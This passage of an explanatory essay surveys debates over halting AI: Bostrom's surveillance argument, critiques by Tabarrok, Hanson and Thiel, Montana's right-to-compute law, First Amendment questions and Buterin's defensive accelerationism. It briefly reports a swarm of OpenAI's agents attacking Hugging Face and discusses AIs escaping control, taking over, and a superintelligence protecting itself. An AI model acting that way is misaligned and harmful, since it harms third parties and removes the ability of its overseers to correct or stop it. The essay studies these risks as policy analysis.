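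Global governance means being able to solve the most serious problems between states, even when a state has strong reasons to cheat or refuse to join. With nuclear weapons, this could mean banning them and inspecting every country "with whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary". So global governance can also threaten privacy, although inspectors would look mainly at governments and the facilities they control. If global warming were worse, authorities could fine polluters afterwards instead of stopping each one in advance, and it would not matter if a few escaped.

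Some dangers would require both global governance and preventive policing. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, every country would need extremely effective controls. Bostrom writes that a state refusing them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. Voters in the refusing country could not choose to keep their privacy and accept the extra risk, since the risk would fall on everyone else too.

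Bostrom does not require global governance to be fair or democratic. He thinks that, for the narrow purpose of stabilising the world, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency could in theory suffice. Anyone who cares about self-government will see this as a serious loss. MIRI's draft agreement comes close to this arrangement in places, since it would give the United States and China vetoes and let members attack countries that never joined.

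### Freedom tags and turnkey totalitarianism

To show what very effective policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until investigators need them.

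Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, and he does not estimate what it would cost to build. He thinks that at this price it might save money by reducing crime.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait to build such a system until they knew they needed it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons in decades of trying, although both accepted that the danger was real. An easy way to cause mass destruction might also appear with only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

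One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". Once every home had a camera, a future government could simply start using the system for other purposes. He suggests technical safeguards, such as encryption that lets the system run only when several independent parties agree and shows each official only what they need. He doesn't know how well this would work in practice. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it kept a government from building something worse in a panic. But he gives no evidence that governments would stop at the careful version.

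Bostrom lists other drawbacks. Despots could use social control to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs no private place to go. Even without punishment, people who knew everything they did was recorded might become duller and more cautious. Global governance would reduce useful competition between states, and if a bad ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good. A world institution would also be further from ordinary people than a national government, so it might seem less legitimate to them and could drift away from the public interest.

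### What Bostrom claims, and how people report it

Bostrom concludes that these dangers provide a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable. He explicitly offers no judgement about the overall balance. He limits the policing his argument supports to stopping acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, which would exclude using the same cameras to catch people who smoke cannabis or criticise the government.

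The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered a TED talk Bostrom gave on the subject. Its article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, reports that he "argued in favour of mass surveillance", although he told the newspaper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The confusion is partly his fault. The summary at the start of his paper tells policymakers that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would need constant, worldwide surveillance, and he deliberately spends very little space on the drawbacks. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily mistake a statement about what safety would require for a recommendation to build a surveillance system.

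Bostrom also thinks that people who had not considered vulnerability before should now view surveillance and global governance more favourably. A critic can reasonably question even this claim.

### Where AI fits

Bostrom's paper only briefly discusses AI as a source of danger. He mentions it alongside biological weapons and killer drone swarms as something that might give states a reason to strike first. In a note, he describes a race to develop superintelligence in which the leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

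He illustrates the same choice with the atomic bomb. Suppose scientists had found a 1% chance that testing it would burn up the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out for certain. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Dario Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build superintelligence during a pause has the same structure.

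Bostrom did not apply his categories to today's AI industry, so this paragraph extends his argument. As long as training a dangerous model takes a vast data centre, only a few companies and states can do it. Their problem resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike" category, and the remedy is an agreement between governments, with inspections of data centres and chip factories. Freedom tags on 8 billion people would add almost nothing, because individuals cannot train a frontier model at home. Stronger domestic surveillance might even make the AI race worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and controlling their people.

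AI would become an easy-nukes problem if small groups could build or run dangerous systems. Better methods and cheaper chips could bring this about by lowering the cost of training. It could also happen overnight if someone published the weights of a dangerous model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Governments would then have to control equipment that people already had at home, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment.

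In one respect the danger from AI would be worse than easy nukes. A person has to want to destroy a city to set off a bomb in it, but a person who builds an uncontrollable AI may only want to make money or satisfy their curiosity. Besides the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to look for everyone who was careless or too optimistic, probably a much larger group. But most of these people would respond to warnings, fines and prison terms, which would not work on someone who wanted to die.

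AI could also cause an accident of the strangelet kind. If governments cooperated perfectly, built one superintelligence together and were wrong about its safety, neither global governance nor surveillance would have helped. Global governance protects against this danger only if the people in charge are willing to stop development, so a supporter of a halt has to argue for stopping as well as for cooperation.

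### Would faster progress be safer?

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) defends political liberty and fast technological progress even if the urn contains black balls. He thinks most dangerous technologies have antidotes. For example, vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered germ. If many people draw from the urn at once, they are more likely to find an antidote before the danger or at the same time.

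The logic is right, but the benefit may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes before the antidote. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that both come in the same handful is 9 in 99, so the black ball still comes first about 45% of the time. Lowering that to about 25% would require drawing 50 at a time.

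Tabarrok's argument from speed is stronger. If an antidote would normally arrive ten years after the danger, doubling the rate of progress would cut the gap to five. But people must also manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions, while an attacker may need to release a germ only once. Tabarrok also assumes that every black ball has an antidote and that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe. Nobody knows whether these assumptions are true.

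His criticism exposes a weakness in how people use Bostrom's argument. Ordinary defences fail against an easy-nukes technology by definition, but officials can't be sure whether they will fail against a new technology before anyone has used it to do harm. Officials might therefore build a surveillance state to prevent a danger that better masks would have stopped.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, drawn up in advance like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He concedes that Bostrom could count this as a form of risk assessment. Bostrom would reply that risk assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it. A rough map of where the danger from AI might lie already exists, and governments disagree about what to do with it.

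### Could surveillance create the people it is meant to stop?

Ćirković's other argument is about the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the argument after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of these people. If so, more surveillance could lead to more repression, which would create more would-be destroyers and seem to justify still more surveillance. He recommends fighting totalitarianism and helping people leave extremist movements.

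His evidence for this is thin. He relies on the novel and on scholars who described a nihilistic streak in totalitarian movements, and does not count how many real extremists had such a history. In the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, which Bostrom mentions as a cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons, came from democratic Japan.

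Bostrom also gives a reason to think that the size of the apocalyptic residual matters less than one would expect. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. That gives four ranges. Halving the residual would move it down by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a range, so the chance of devastation would fall by

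0.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.5 percentage points.

This is in line with Bostrom's own guess of 5 or 10%. By the same calculation, if surveillance doubled the number of people who wanted to destroy everything, the risk would rise by only about 7.5 percentage points, and good policing might more than offset that. If repression multiplied their number by ten, the risk would rise by 25 points, so Ćirković's worry would be serious for a very brutal regime.

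Ćirković calls his proposals additions to Bostrom's argument and defends Bostrom against what he considers misreadings, including one in Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023). As he understands Bostrom, the proposed measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

Some costs of surveillance do not depend on the size of the threat. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones monitored by AI. Even if honest officials ran a worldwide system of these tags well and with the consent of most voters, people would find it harder to try out strange ideas, since they often need privacy before they are ready to defend them. If the AI wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have 8,000 innocent people to question daily. And if everyone relied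 on the system, they might neglect vaccines, shelters and other defences that would save lives when it failed.

### The danger from a world state

Tabarrok goes further and argues that Bostrom's world government would increase the risk of catastrophe, an objection that applies even if one gives no weight to liberty. To keep the peace, the government would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame minorities for its failures, block any technology that might create rivals, and acquire dangerous weapons for itself. Governments caused many of history's worst mass killings and famines inside their own borders, and under a world state there would be no other country to intervene or take in refugees.

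Tabarrok acknowledges that Bostrom makes no overall recommendation, but disputes the narrower claim that surveillance would make the world safer, so replying that Bostrom gives only a pro tanto reason does not fully answer him. A better reply is that global governance need not mean a world state. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as a success. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate policing of a few dangerous technologies might help. His case is therefore much stronger against freedom tags than against a treaty limited to AI chips and data centres.

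But another of his objections does apply to a treaty. Governments that have the power to solve a problem often don't use it well. Many subsidise farming and fossil fuels, although economists have long pointed out the harm. He also thinks restrictions bind the wrong people. If governments banned the laser method of enriching uranium, companies that wanted it for nuclear power would obey, while North Korea might not. Bostrom uses the same technology as his example of research people should avoid. Which of them is right depends on whether anyone can enforce the ban on states like North Korea, which is why MIRI's draft includes export controls and military force against countries that refuse to join.

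Tabarrok expects governments to pursue military uses of AI, or rules that protect large technology companies from competition, before they slow the technology down for everyone's benefit. Like Nora Belrose, he worries that clumsy rules would slow safety research too. MIRI's proposal might allow lighter checks for military data centres, in which case a university lab could face stricter inspection than an army.

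## Libertarian and accelerationist objections to an enforced halt

Tabarrok objected to world government in general. Other critics object specifically to halting AI, for two reasons that people often confuse. The first is that the control needed to enforce a halt would itself be a disaster, possibly a worse one than the disaster its supporters hope to prevent. The second is that people have a right to compute, do research and publish without asking permission, even if a rule against doing so would work. If inspectors stayed within narrow limits for decades, critics who worry about consequences might change their minds, but those who believe in a right to compute would still object to the inspections themselves.

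Most of these critics are libertarians, who want a small state, or accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster and count lost progress among the main harms of a halt.

### From a handful of companies to most computers

The economist Robin Hanson argues from consequences in *AI pause regs look risky*, a post of September 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. People usually deal with dangerous agents by suing them, or by threatening to retaliate where there is no law. Hanson thinks these methods work among agents of roughly equal power, and he understands why some people fear AIs that might become strong enough, and coordinate well enough, to take over. His complaint is about the regulator these people ask for. He expects it to grow, for the following reasons:

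1. Today only a few American and Chinese companies can build the most capable AI, so a treaty between two governments looks sufficient.
2. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the last four years (Hanson's range is threefold to thirtyfold). Each year, more countries and companies can afford AI of any given ability.
3. A regulator that wanted to keep the same grip on AI of that ability would have to watch all of them. It might begin with specialised chips and data centres, but it would soon have to add other hardware that had become good enough.
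4. AI has no clear border with other software. The regulator could write its rules for the structure that today's best systems share, but developers could try a vast number of other structures, and most software is in some sense a system that helps people do things.
5. Agencies tend to widen their scope even when public opinion and technology stay the same. An AI agency could therefore end up covering most computers and most programs.

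Some people have proposed rules that would cover only the most powerful AIs of the moment and exempt older ones. Hanson thinks this might make sense if the strongest AIs could keep the weaker ones in check. But holding back the strongest AIs lets everyone else catch up, so the number of parties at the top grows anyway. A halt has this effect by design, since its purpose is to stop the frontier from moving.

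Hanson thinks even a regulator that only decided who could build the top systems would amount to a world government, because many nations would soon have to obey it. Governments have mostly given global regulators only the power to scold or nudge. Hanson also doubts that the regulator would do its job well, because he thinks regulation works best on concrete harms that people have already seen, and in settled industries, since rules tend to block change. AI is not a settled industry, and the harms a halt would prevent are not concrete ones that people have already seen.

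Supporters of a halt have a good reply to the argument from falling prices. Hanson's figure describes the price of using AI, while MIRI's draft treaty mainly limits training, and the two costs need not fall at the same speed. At his rate, $100 million worth of answers would cost $10,000 after four years. But prices have fallen partly because companies kept making better chips and finding better methods, and Hanson assumes the trend would continue under a halt that restricts both. Those restrictions would themselves reduce liberty, though. Supporters can limit the number of people they must watch only by restricting researchers and chip makers more, and even a complete research ban would leave people with the chips and methods they already have.

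MIRI's draft rule against keeping more than 16 H100s outside a supervised site avoids much of the problem of defining AI, because it counts chips and would apply whatever program they were running. But the problem returns inside the site, where inspectors would have to decide whether a job is AI training or, for instance, a climate simulation.

Concrete harms are also easier to find than they used to be. By the time Hanson wrote, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But lawsuits and better security can handle harms like this attack on one company, and the AI takeover that would justify a worldwide halt is still a forecast.

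In a note added on 9 September, Hanson argues that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would teach them little about how to control it. Under MIRI's plan researchers could still study existing models, but those may differ from a superintelligence in the ways that matter. A reader answered in the comments that haste is making AI companies careless, and guessed that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes. If so, companies could make AI a good deal safer by taking the time to apply what they already know. That would support a limited pause better than an indefinite halt, since companies would run out of known precautions to apply.

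Hanson grants that if a problem is bad enough, it can make sense to risk unreliable and damaging remedies, so the key question is how severe and urgent the danger from escaped AIs is. Another reader asked him how likely he thinks human extinction is and how much it would matter, since he has often suggested that humanity's descendants will be AIs or something like them. Someone who regards AIs as heirs could oppose a halt even if they agreed with its supporters about the risks.

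### Control of chips as a source of power

Critics of strict chip controls argue that the regulator would be dangerous from the first day, even if it never grew. Whoever decided who may use the world's AI chips would control something that nearly every industry and army wants, and would need severe powers to enforce those decisions. A ruler could use both to stay in office. These critics think the danger is greatest now, when many democracies are weakening, and that a permanent tyranny could contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future at all. They may be wrong about the size of this danger, but if it exists at all, supporters of a halt have to show that it is smaller than the danger the halt removes.

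The usual defence compares chips with nuclear material. Governments do not let people keep enriched uranium without supervision, and hardly anyone regards this as tyranny. Supporters of a halt see a large AI cluster as the same sort of regulated property. It is expensive and hard to hide, its parts come from a few firms, and its owner could use it to help cause a catastrophe. Under MIRI's draft, most owners would keep their clusters but use them under supervision.

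The critics reply that uranium, apart from the depleted kind, has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow it from the mine to the reactor without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip, however, is useful for almost anything a computer can do. To stop a dangerous use, inspectors must learn something about how people use the chips, and the critics know of no technique that would identify only the dangerous jobs and keep nearly everyone else's private. Nuclear controls also failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, so an AI treaty that must never fail would have to be stronger than the nuclear model its supporters cite.

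The slow connections between chips that MIRI suggests for some sites may close part of the gap, because inspectors could check the wiring, much as an electrical inspector does, without examining people's work. But customers whose lawful work needs fast connections would still have to accept closer inspection, and for them the comparison with uranium fails. The critics accept some export controls and some rules that make chip sellers check who their customers are, so both sides agree that governments may regulate chips but disagree about how tightly.

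### Thiel's one-world state

Hanson worries that a regulator would gradually grow, while Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, worries that frightened people would ask for a world ruler. Thiel calls this ruler the Antichrist, in Christian tradition a deceiver who gains power before the end of the world. In the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now*, he described the type as someone who wants to dominate the world and create a single world state, and suggested Nero and perhaps Napoleon as early examples.

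Peter Thiel applied his idea of the Antichrist to AI on 26 June 2025, in a podcast with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Interesting Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025). According to The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel said that people who discuss existential risks should also discuss the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state", because one-world governance is "the default political solution people have" for all such dangers. He suggested that the Antichrist would rise by stoking fear of environmental disaster, nuclear weapons and AI. *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, from the Christian outlet WORLD, summarises the point as a bad trade, in which people give up freedom because its risks frighten them.

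*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs Thiel's accelerationist argument roughly as follows. Without growth, people fight over a limited pool of resources, so stagnation leads to conflict. AI seems to be the only technology likely to bring growth in the near future. Societies should therefore accept more risk from new technologies than they do now in exchange for faster growth. A supporter of a halt can accept the claim about conflict and still reject the conclusion, because MIRI's draft would allow people to use existing models and develop specialised AI for medicine or robotics. It is unknown how much growth this would preserve, and anyone who expects most growth to come from more general systems will think the loss is large.

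Thiel is right that some serious thinkers, including Bostrom, reach for global solutions. Bostrom would also have accepted a single superpower in an emergency. But a treaty that the United States and China can each veto is some way from a one-world state. Fear of AI has also grown much stronger since the interview, and by late 2026 it had led to voluntary pauses, a channel for warnings and calls for national laws, while President Trump was still promising not to stifle the industry. Scott Alexander predicted that people would turn against strong controls once these affected their own computers. So far, his prediction fits the record better than Thiel's, although a disaster that killed many people could quickly change the politics.

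Douthat raised a different problem, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* He reminded Thiel of his investments in AI, Palantir, and surveillance and military technology, and suggested that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order might use the tools Thiel was building. A would-be world ruler would need the means to watch people as well as an excuse to do it, so someone who fears such a ruler has reason to be wary of both.

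### Montana's right to compute

The rights objection is already law in Montana, where the governor signed Senate Bill 212 on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression also contain a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. Government restrictions on owning or using these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, calls the standard in New Hampshire's similar bill strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

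The test has three parts. First, the government needs a compelling interest, which Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means could not serve. Examples include tackling fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centres. Second, the government must be able to demonstrate that the restriction is necessary. Third, it must tailor the rule narrowly, so that it restricts little beyond what the purpose requires.

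Montana law defines "computational resources" as any tool, digital or analog, that helps people compute, store or send information. On its face, this covers a slide rule. Hanson argued that a regulator could find no clear border around AI, and Montana's legislators avoided that problem by protecting AI and other computing tools alike.

An earlier draft of the Montana bill would have accepted only compelling interests in public health or safety as justification, but the final law lets officials cite other interests too. The bill's original title also called for "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure under AI control. The final version only requires operators to write a reasonable risk management policy, which they may do after they start using the system. Someone who wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI would probably have preferred the shutdown capabilities.

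If Montana adopted MIRI's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as state law, the state would probably lose a court challenge. Preventing human extinction would surely count as an interest of the highest order. Showing that the ceiling was necessary would be much harder, because MIRI's own team concedes that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because companies could train their models in Idaho instead.

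The Act could not stop a global halt. It binds only the state and its local governments, and its text rules out any conflict with federal law, so a law Congress passed to carry out a treaty would apply in Montana. A future Montana legislature could also repeal the Act, and the right would then survive only if a court agreed that the constitution contains it.

Adam Thierer, a fellow at a free-market think tank, told a reporter that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof", so that innovators are innocent until proven guilty (R Street Institute, *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*). In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault describe a family told by officials that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They consider this an infringement because the family has harmed nobody, and they want governments to regulate harmful conduct,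 not computing capacity. They admit that California's SB 1047 bill was meant to reach only the largest developers, but they think it would have made it easier to regulate at any threshold later.

A halt instead limits capacity, because its supporters expect that nobody would be left to punish the harmful conduct afterwards. This is their best reply to Thierer, and existing law partly supports it, since governments license nuclear material before anyone misuses it. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), Leslie Zellers compares the right to compute with smoking, which states ban indoors because one person's right ends where another's begins. Her organisation, the Local Solutions Support Center, opposes the bills because they restrict local governments. A training run with a 10% chance of killing other people would fail her test. But the danger of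 nuclear bombs has been demonstrated, while the danger from a large cluster rests on arguments that many experts reject. Libertarians can agree that nobody has a right to impose a grave risk on others and still ask the government to prove that the risk exists.

Few states have followed Montana. In May 2026, Route Fifty counted similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Montana's law is nearly identical to the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group whose drafts state legislators often copy.

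New Hampshire's HB 1124 reached the Senate but did not become law, and by June it had gone to "interim study" (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, 2025), but the full House had not voted on it by July. South Carolina's bill has been in a House committee since its introduction in January (South Carolina General Assembly, *Right to Compute Act*, 2025). A similar bill in Idaho never got out of committee, and South Dakota's legislators have considered one.

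Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* mentions Idaho and South Dakota and reports a common criticism that these laws, though written in the language of personal freedom, mainly help large companies build data centres without interference from towns and states. Montana's list of compelling interests does allow officials to act against nuisances from data centres. Still, companies planning data centres often face regulators today, while families with home servers do not.

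### Would the First Amendment protect training?

Montana's law does not bind the federal government, so a right that could stop a federal halt would have to come from the US Constitution. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, from the think tank Brookings, considered whether it contains one after an open letter in March 2023 called for a government moratorium if the labs would not stop on their own. According to the paper, the First Amendment protects people's freedom to receive information, including from the internet. If a company builds a large dataset without breaking copyright law or any contract, there is a "good (though untested) argument" that the amendment gives it a right to train a model on that data.

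The argument is plausible for data collection, because a company that collects public text is doing on a large scale what a reader does in a library. The step from a right to receive information to a right to perform 10^25 operations on it is doubtful.

American courts have ruled on a related question, whether computer code counts as speech. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence under its arms-export rules to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expression, and that officials could not require a licence before he published it. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling.

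In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A third court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had published a program for unlocking DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does when run, even if this also restricts some speech. None of these cases reached the Supreme Court or involved training an AI model.

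These rulings would probably help researchers more than data-centre owners. A ceiling on FLOP applies whatever the training data is about, so a court that followed *Corley* could treat it as a rule about what machines do and judge it by a milder test than strict scrutiny. Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend. An agency that forbade the doctoral student to publish her cheaper training method would be blocking publication in advance because of its content, and American courts are especially hostile to that. Supporters of a halt could cite the hydrogen-bomb case of 1979, in which a judge at first blocked the magazine's article, but they would have to persuade a judge that a paper on training methods is as dangerous as the design of a bomb.

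Brookings asked whether a moratorium would cover only the training of large systems, or also technologies that let people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. A ceiling on compute is the part of a halt most likely to survive in court, but it needs a research ban to stay effective, and the ban is the part a court would be most likely to strike down.

A treaty would not override the Constitution. In the lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. Chinese researchers could not rely on any of these cases, so under a treaty run by the United States and China, the First Amendment might protect people in the United States while people in China had no similar protection.

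Brookings also doubted that any federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission exists to protect competition, and a moratorium would make competitors act together. Congress has broad but limited power to regulate commerce. Companies would challenge a moratorium in court immediately. Since then, the Commerce Department has made Anthropic switch off its most capable models, so the federal government has found ways to stop a company from running AI. A general ban on training would be a much larger step, and supporters of a halt would do better to ask Congress for a new law than to rely on an agency's existing powers.

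### Where the critics disagree

Brookings thought a moratorium could not be enforced effectively. The government would not raid companies as it had raided bars during Prohibition, and it lacked the staff to check compliance, so it would have to rely on companies to certify their own good behaviour. Without a whistleblower, cheating would be nearly impossible to detect. Hanson fears the opposite, a regulator that reaches most of the world's computers. A halt can hardly be both at once, but weak enforcement could lead to a powerful regulator if governments caught people cheating and then asked for stronger powers.

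MIRI's plan to track chips and look for data centres by satellite would address much of Brookings' objection, but the objection would still apply to clusters of a few dozen chips.

The critics also disagree about whether any danger could justify an enforced halt. Hanson treats this as an open question of fact. Thiel talks about two catastrophes and, in his interviewer Peter Robinson's summary, complains that people do not worry enough about world government. The critics who distrust chip controls want governments to compare the risks of AI and of enforcement before acting. In principle, all these critics could accept a halt if the danger from AI were large enough and the danger from enforcement small enough.

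Barkley and Chinault leave much less room for a halt. They accept that a strong and specific reason can justify a narrow restriction, and they support safeguards for critical infrastructure. But they consider it an infringement for the state to require a startup to get a licence simply because its product uses advanced AI, and a halt would need licences of some kind. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment went further. It would have provided that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception for compelling interests. NH Cornerstone's *CACR6* shows that a House committee recommended against the amendment by 17 votes to 0, and that the House killed it in January 2026.

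## Defensive accelerationism and a temporary hardware pause

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares the critics' fear of a powerful regulator, but he also thinks AI might kill everyone. His late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" introduced a position he named d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power over them. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called this approach "pro-freedom and democratic".

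In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) added what he would do if AI became dangerous before the defences were ready. He would start with legal liability and, as a last resort, cut the world's computing power for a year or two.

### Two fears

In 2023 Buterin argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent AI reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans would be in the way of both. He called this argument speculative but thought it had survived more than a decade of criticism. He wrote that some societies would survive a nuclear war or an engineered plague and could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody alive. He also worried that people might end up as the pets of a friendly one.

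Buterin also fears central authority. Emperors could not watch everyone, so a regime's opponents could usually find a distant place to hide and regroup. AI could remove that limit on surveillance. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worried that 500 people, or a board of five, could one day control a country in a similar way. Robots would obey orders to shoot that human soldiers sometimes refuse. He therefore distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and rely on it to behave well.

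Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by a single group with a ten-year lead. The group might be a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. This made him wonder whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing. But the question left out who would enforce the delay. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would enforce it, so some people who voted against a monopoly might have disliked that arrangement too.

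### Defences that need nobody in charge

Buterin uses Switzerland to explain why defence and freedom go together. Its mountains made it hard to invade, which helped its people govern themselves. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest takes over, or to accept a permanent protector. He cites Bostrom's freedom tags as something people might accept if they wanted safety and did not care who held power. He also thinks central authorities can cause the danger themselves. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and government-funded experiments on viruses may have started the pandemic, although scientists still dispute this.

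| Field | Defences Buterin wants | What people might accept without them |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Cleaner indoor air, early detection in wastewater, cheap tests, vaccines that anyone can inspect and make | Lockdowns and compulsory vaccination |
| Cyber security | Better-protected operating systems, security chips, software with mathematical proofs that it works | Surveillance of internet users to catch hackers |
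| Physical resilience | Local energy and supplies, communications that survive a war | Dependence on whoever controls the supply chains |
| Information | Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users with opposing views agree on them; prediction markets | Official censorship |

Some of his examples fit the programme badly. He praises Starlink's satellites for keeping Ukraine online, but one company owns them and can decide who gets a connection. By contrast, anyone with the right equipment could make an open-source vaccine. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses this ideal as "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

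His most detailed example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists identify a new virus, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most people do nothing more at first, because filters already clean the air around them. Later, the rules are to put on a mask if the tester beeps and to stay at home after a positive test. About 60% of people follow them, and two months later the virus has gone.

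The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others and that filters halve this number. If the 60% who follow the rules each spread the virus 60% less, they reduce total spread by 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Each infected person then infects

3 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.96

others, so the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters the number would be 1.92, and the virus would keep spreading.

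In this story, thousands of devices share their readings using zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets a device show that its data is valid without revealing whose it is. Health officials could see where the virus was without tracking anyone's phone or knowing who was ill. Bostrom's police would have to find the person who planned to release the germ, whereas Buterin's filters would make the release much less harmful.

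The example depends on how contagious the virus is, though. If each infected person normally infected ten others, the same measures would reduce that only to 3.2. To bring it down to one, the filters would have to remove about 84% of the spread instead of half.

### Liability first

Buterin found the criticism of d/acc from people who work on AI safety the most compelling. They said d/acc might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, building good things faster would not be enough, and somebody would have to slow down the dangerous ones.

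Buterin therefore asked which rules he would support if the danger were high and perhaps five years away. He is wary of rules that fit only today's technology. California's SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek-V3 reached near-frontier quality on a reported $6 million, excluding the company's earlier research and experiments. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

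He prefers to start with liability, which means letting victims sue. It could apply to several groups:

- **Users** decide what an AI does. If they have to pay for the damage, they will prefer tools that follow instructions to agents that act on their own.
- **Deployers**, the companies that offer AI as a service, can pay when a user is poor or anonymous.
- **Developers** usually have money too, and they have a lot of influence over how safe a model is.
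- **Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks** would have a reason to secure it. A laboratory might have to pay if an AI hacked its machines and used them to make a virus.

OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have had a rich company to sue. But if the agents had used Hugging Face's computers to harm someone else, Buterin's rule for hijacked equipment could have made Hugging Face pay as well, even though it was a victim.

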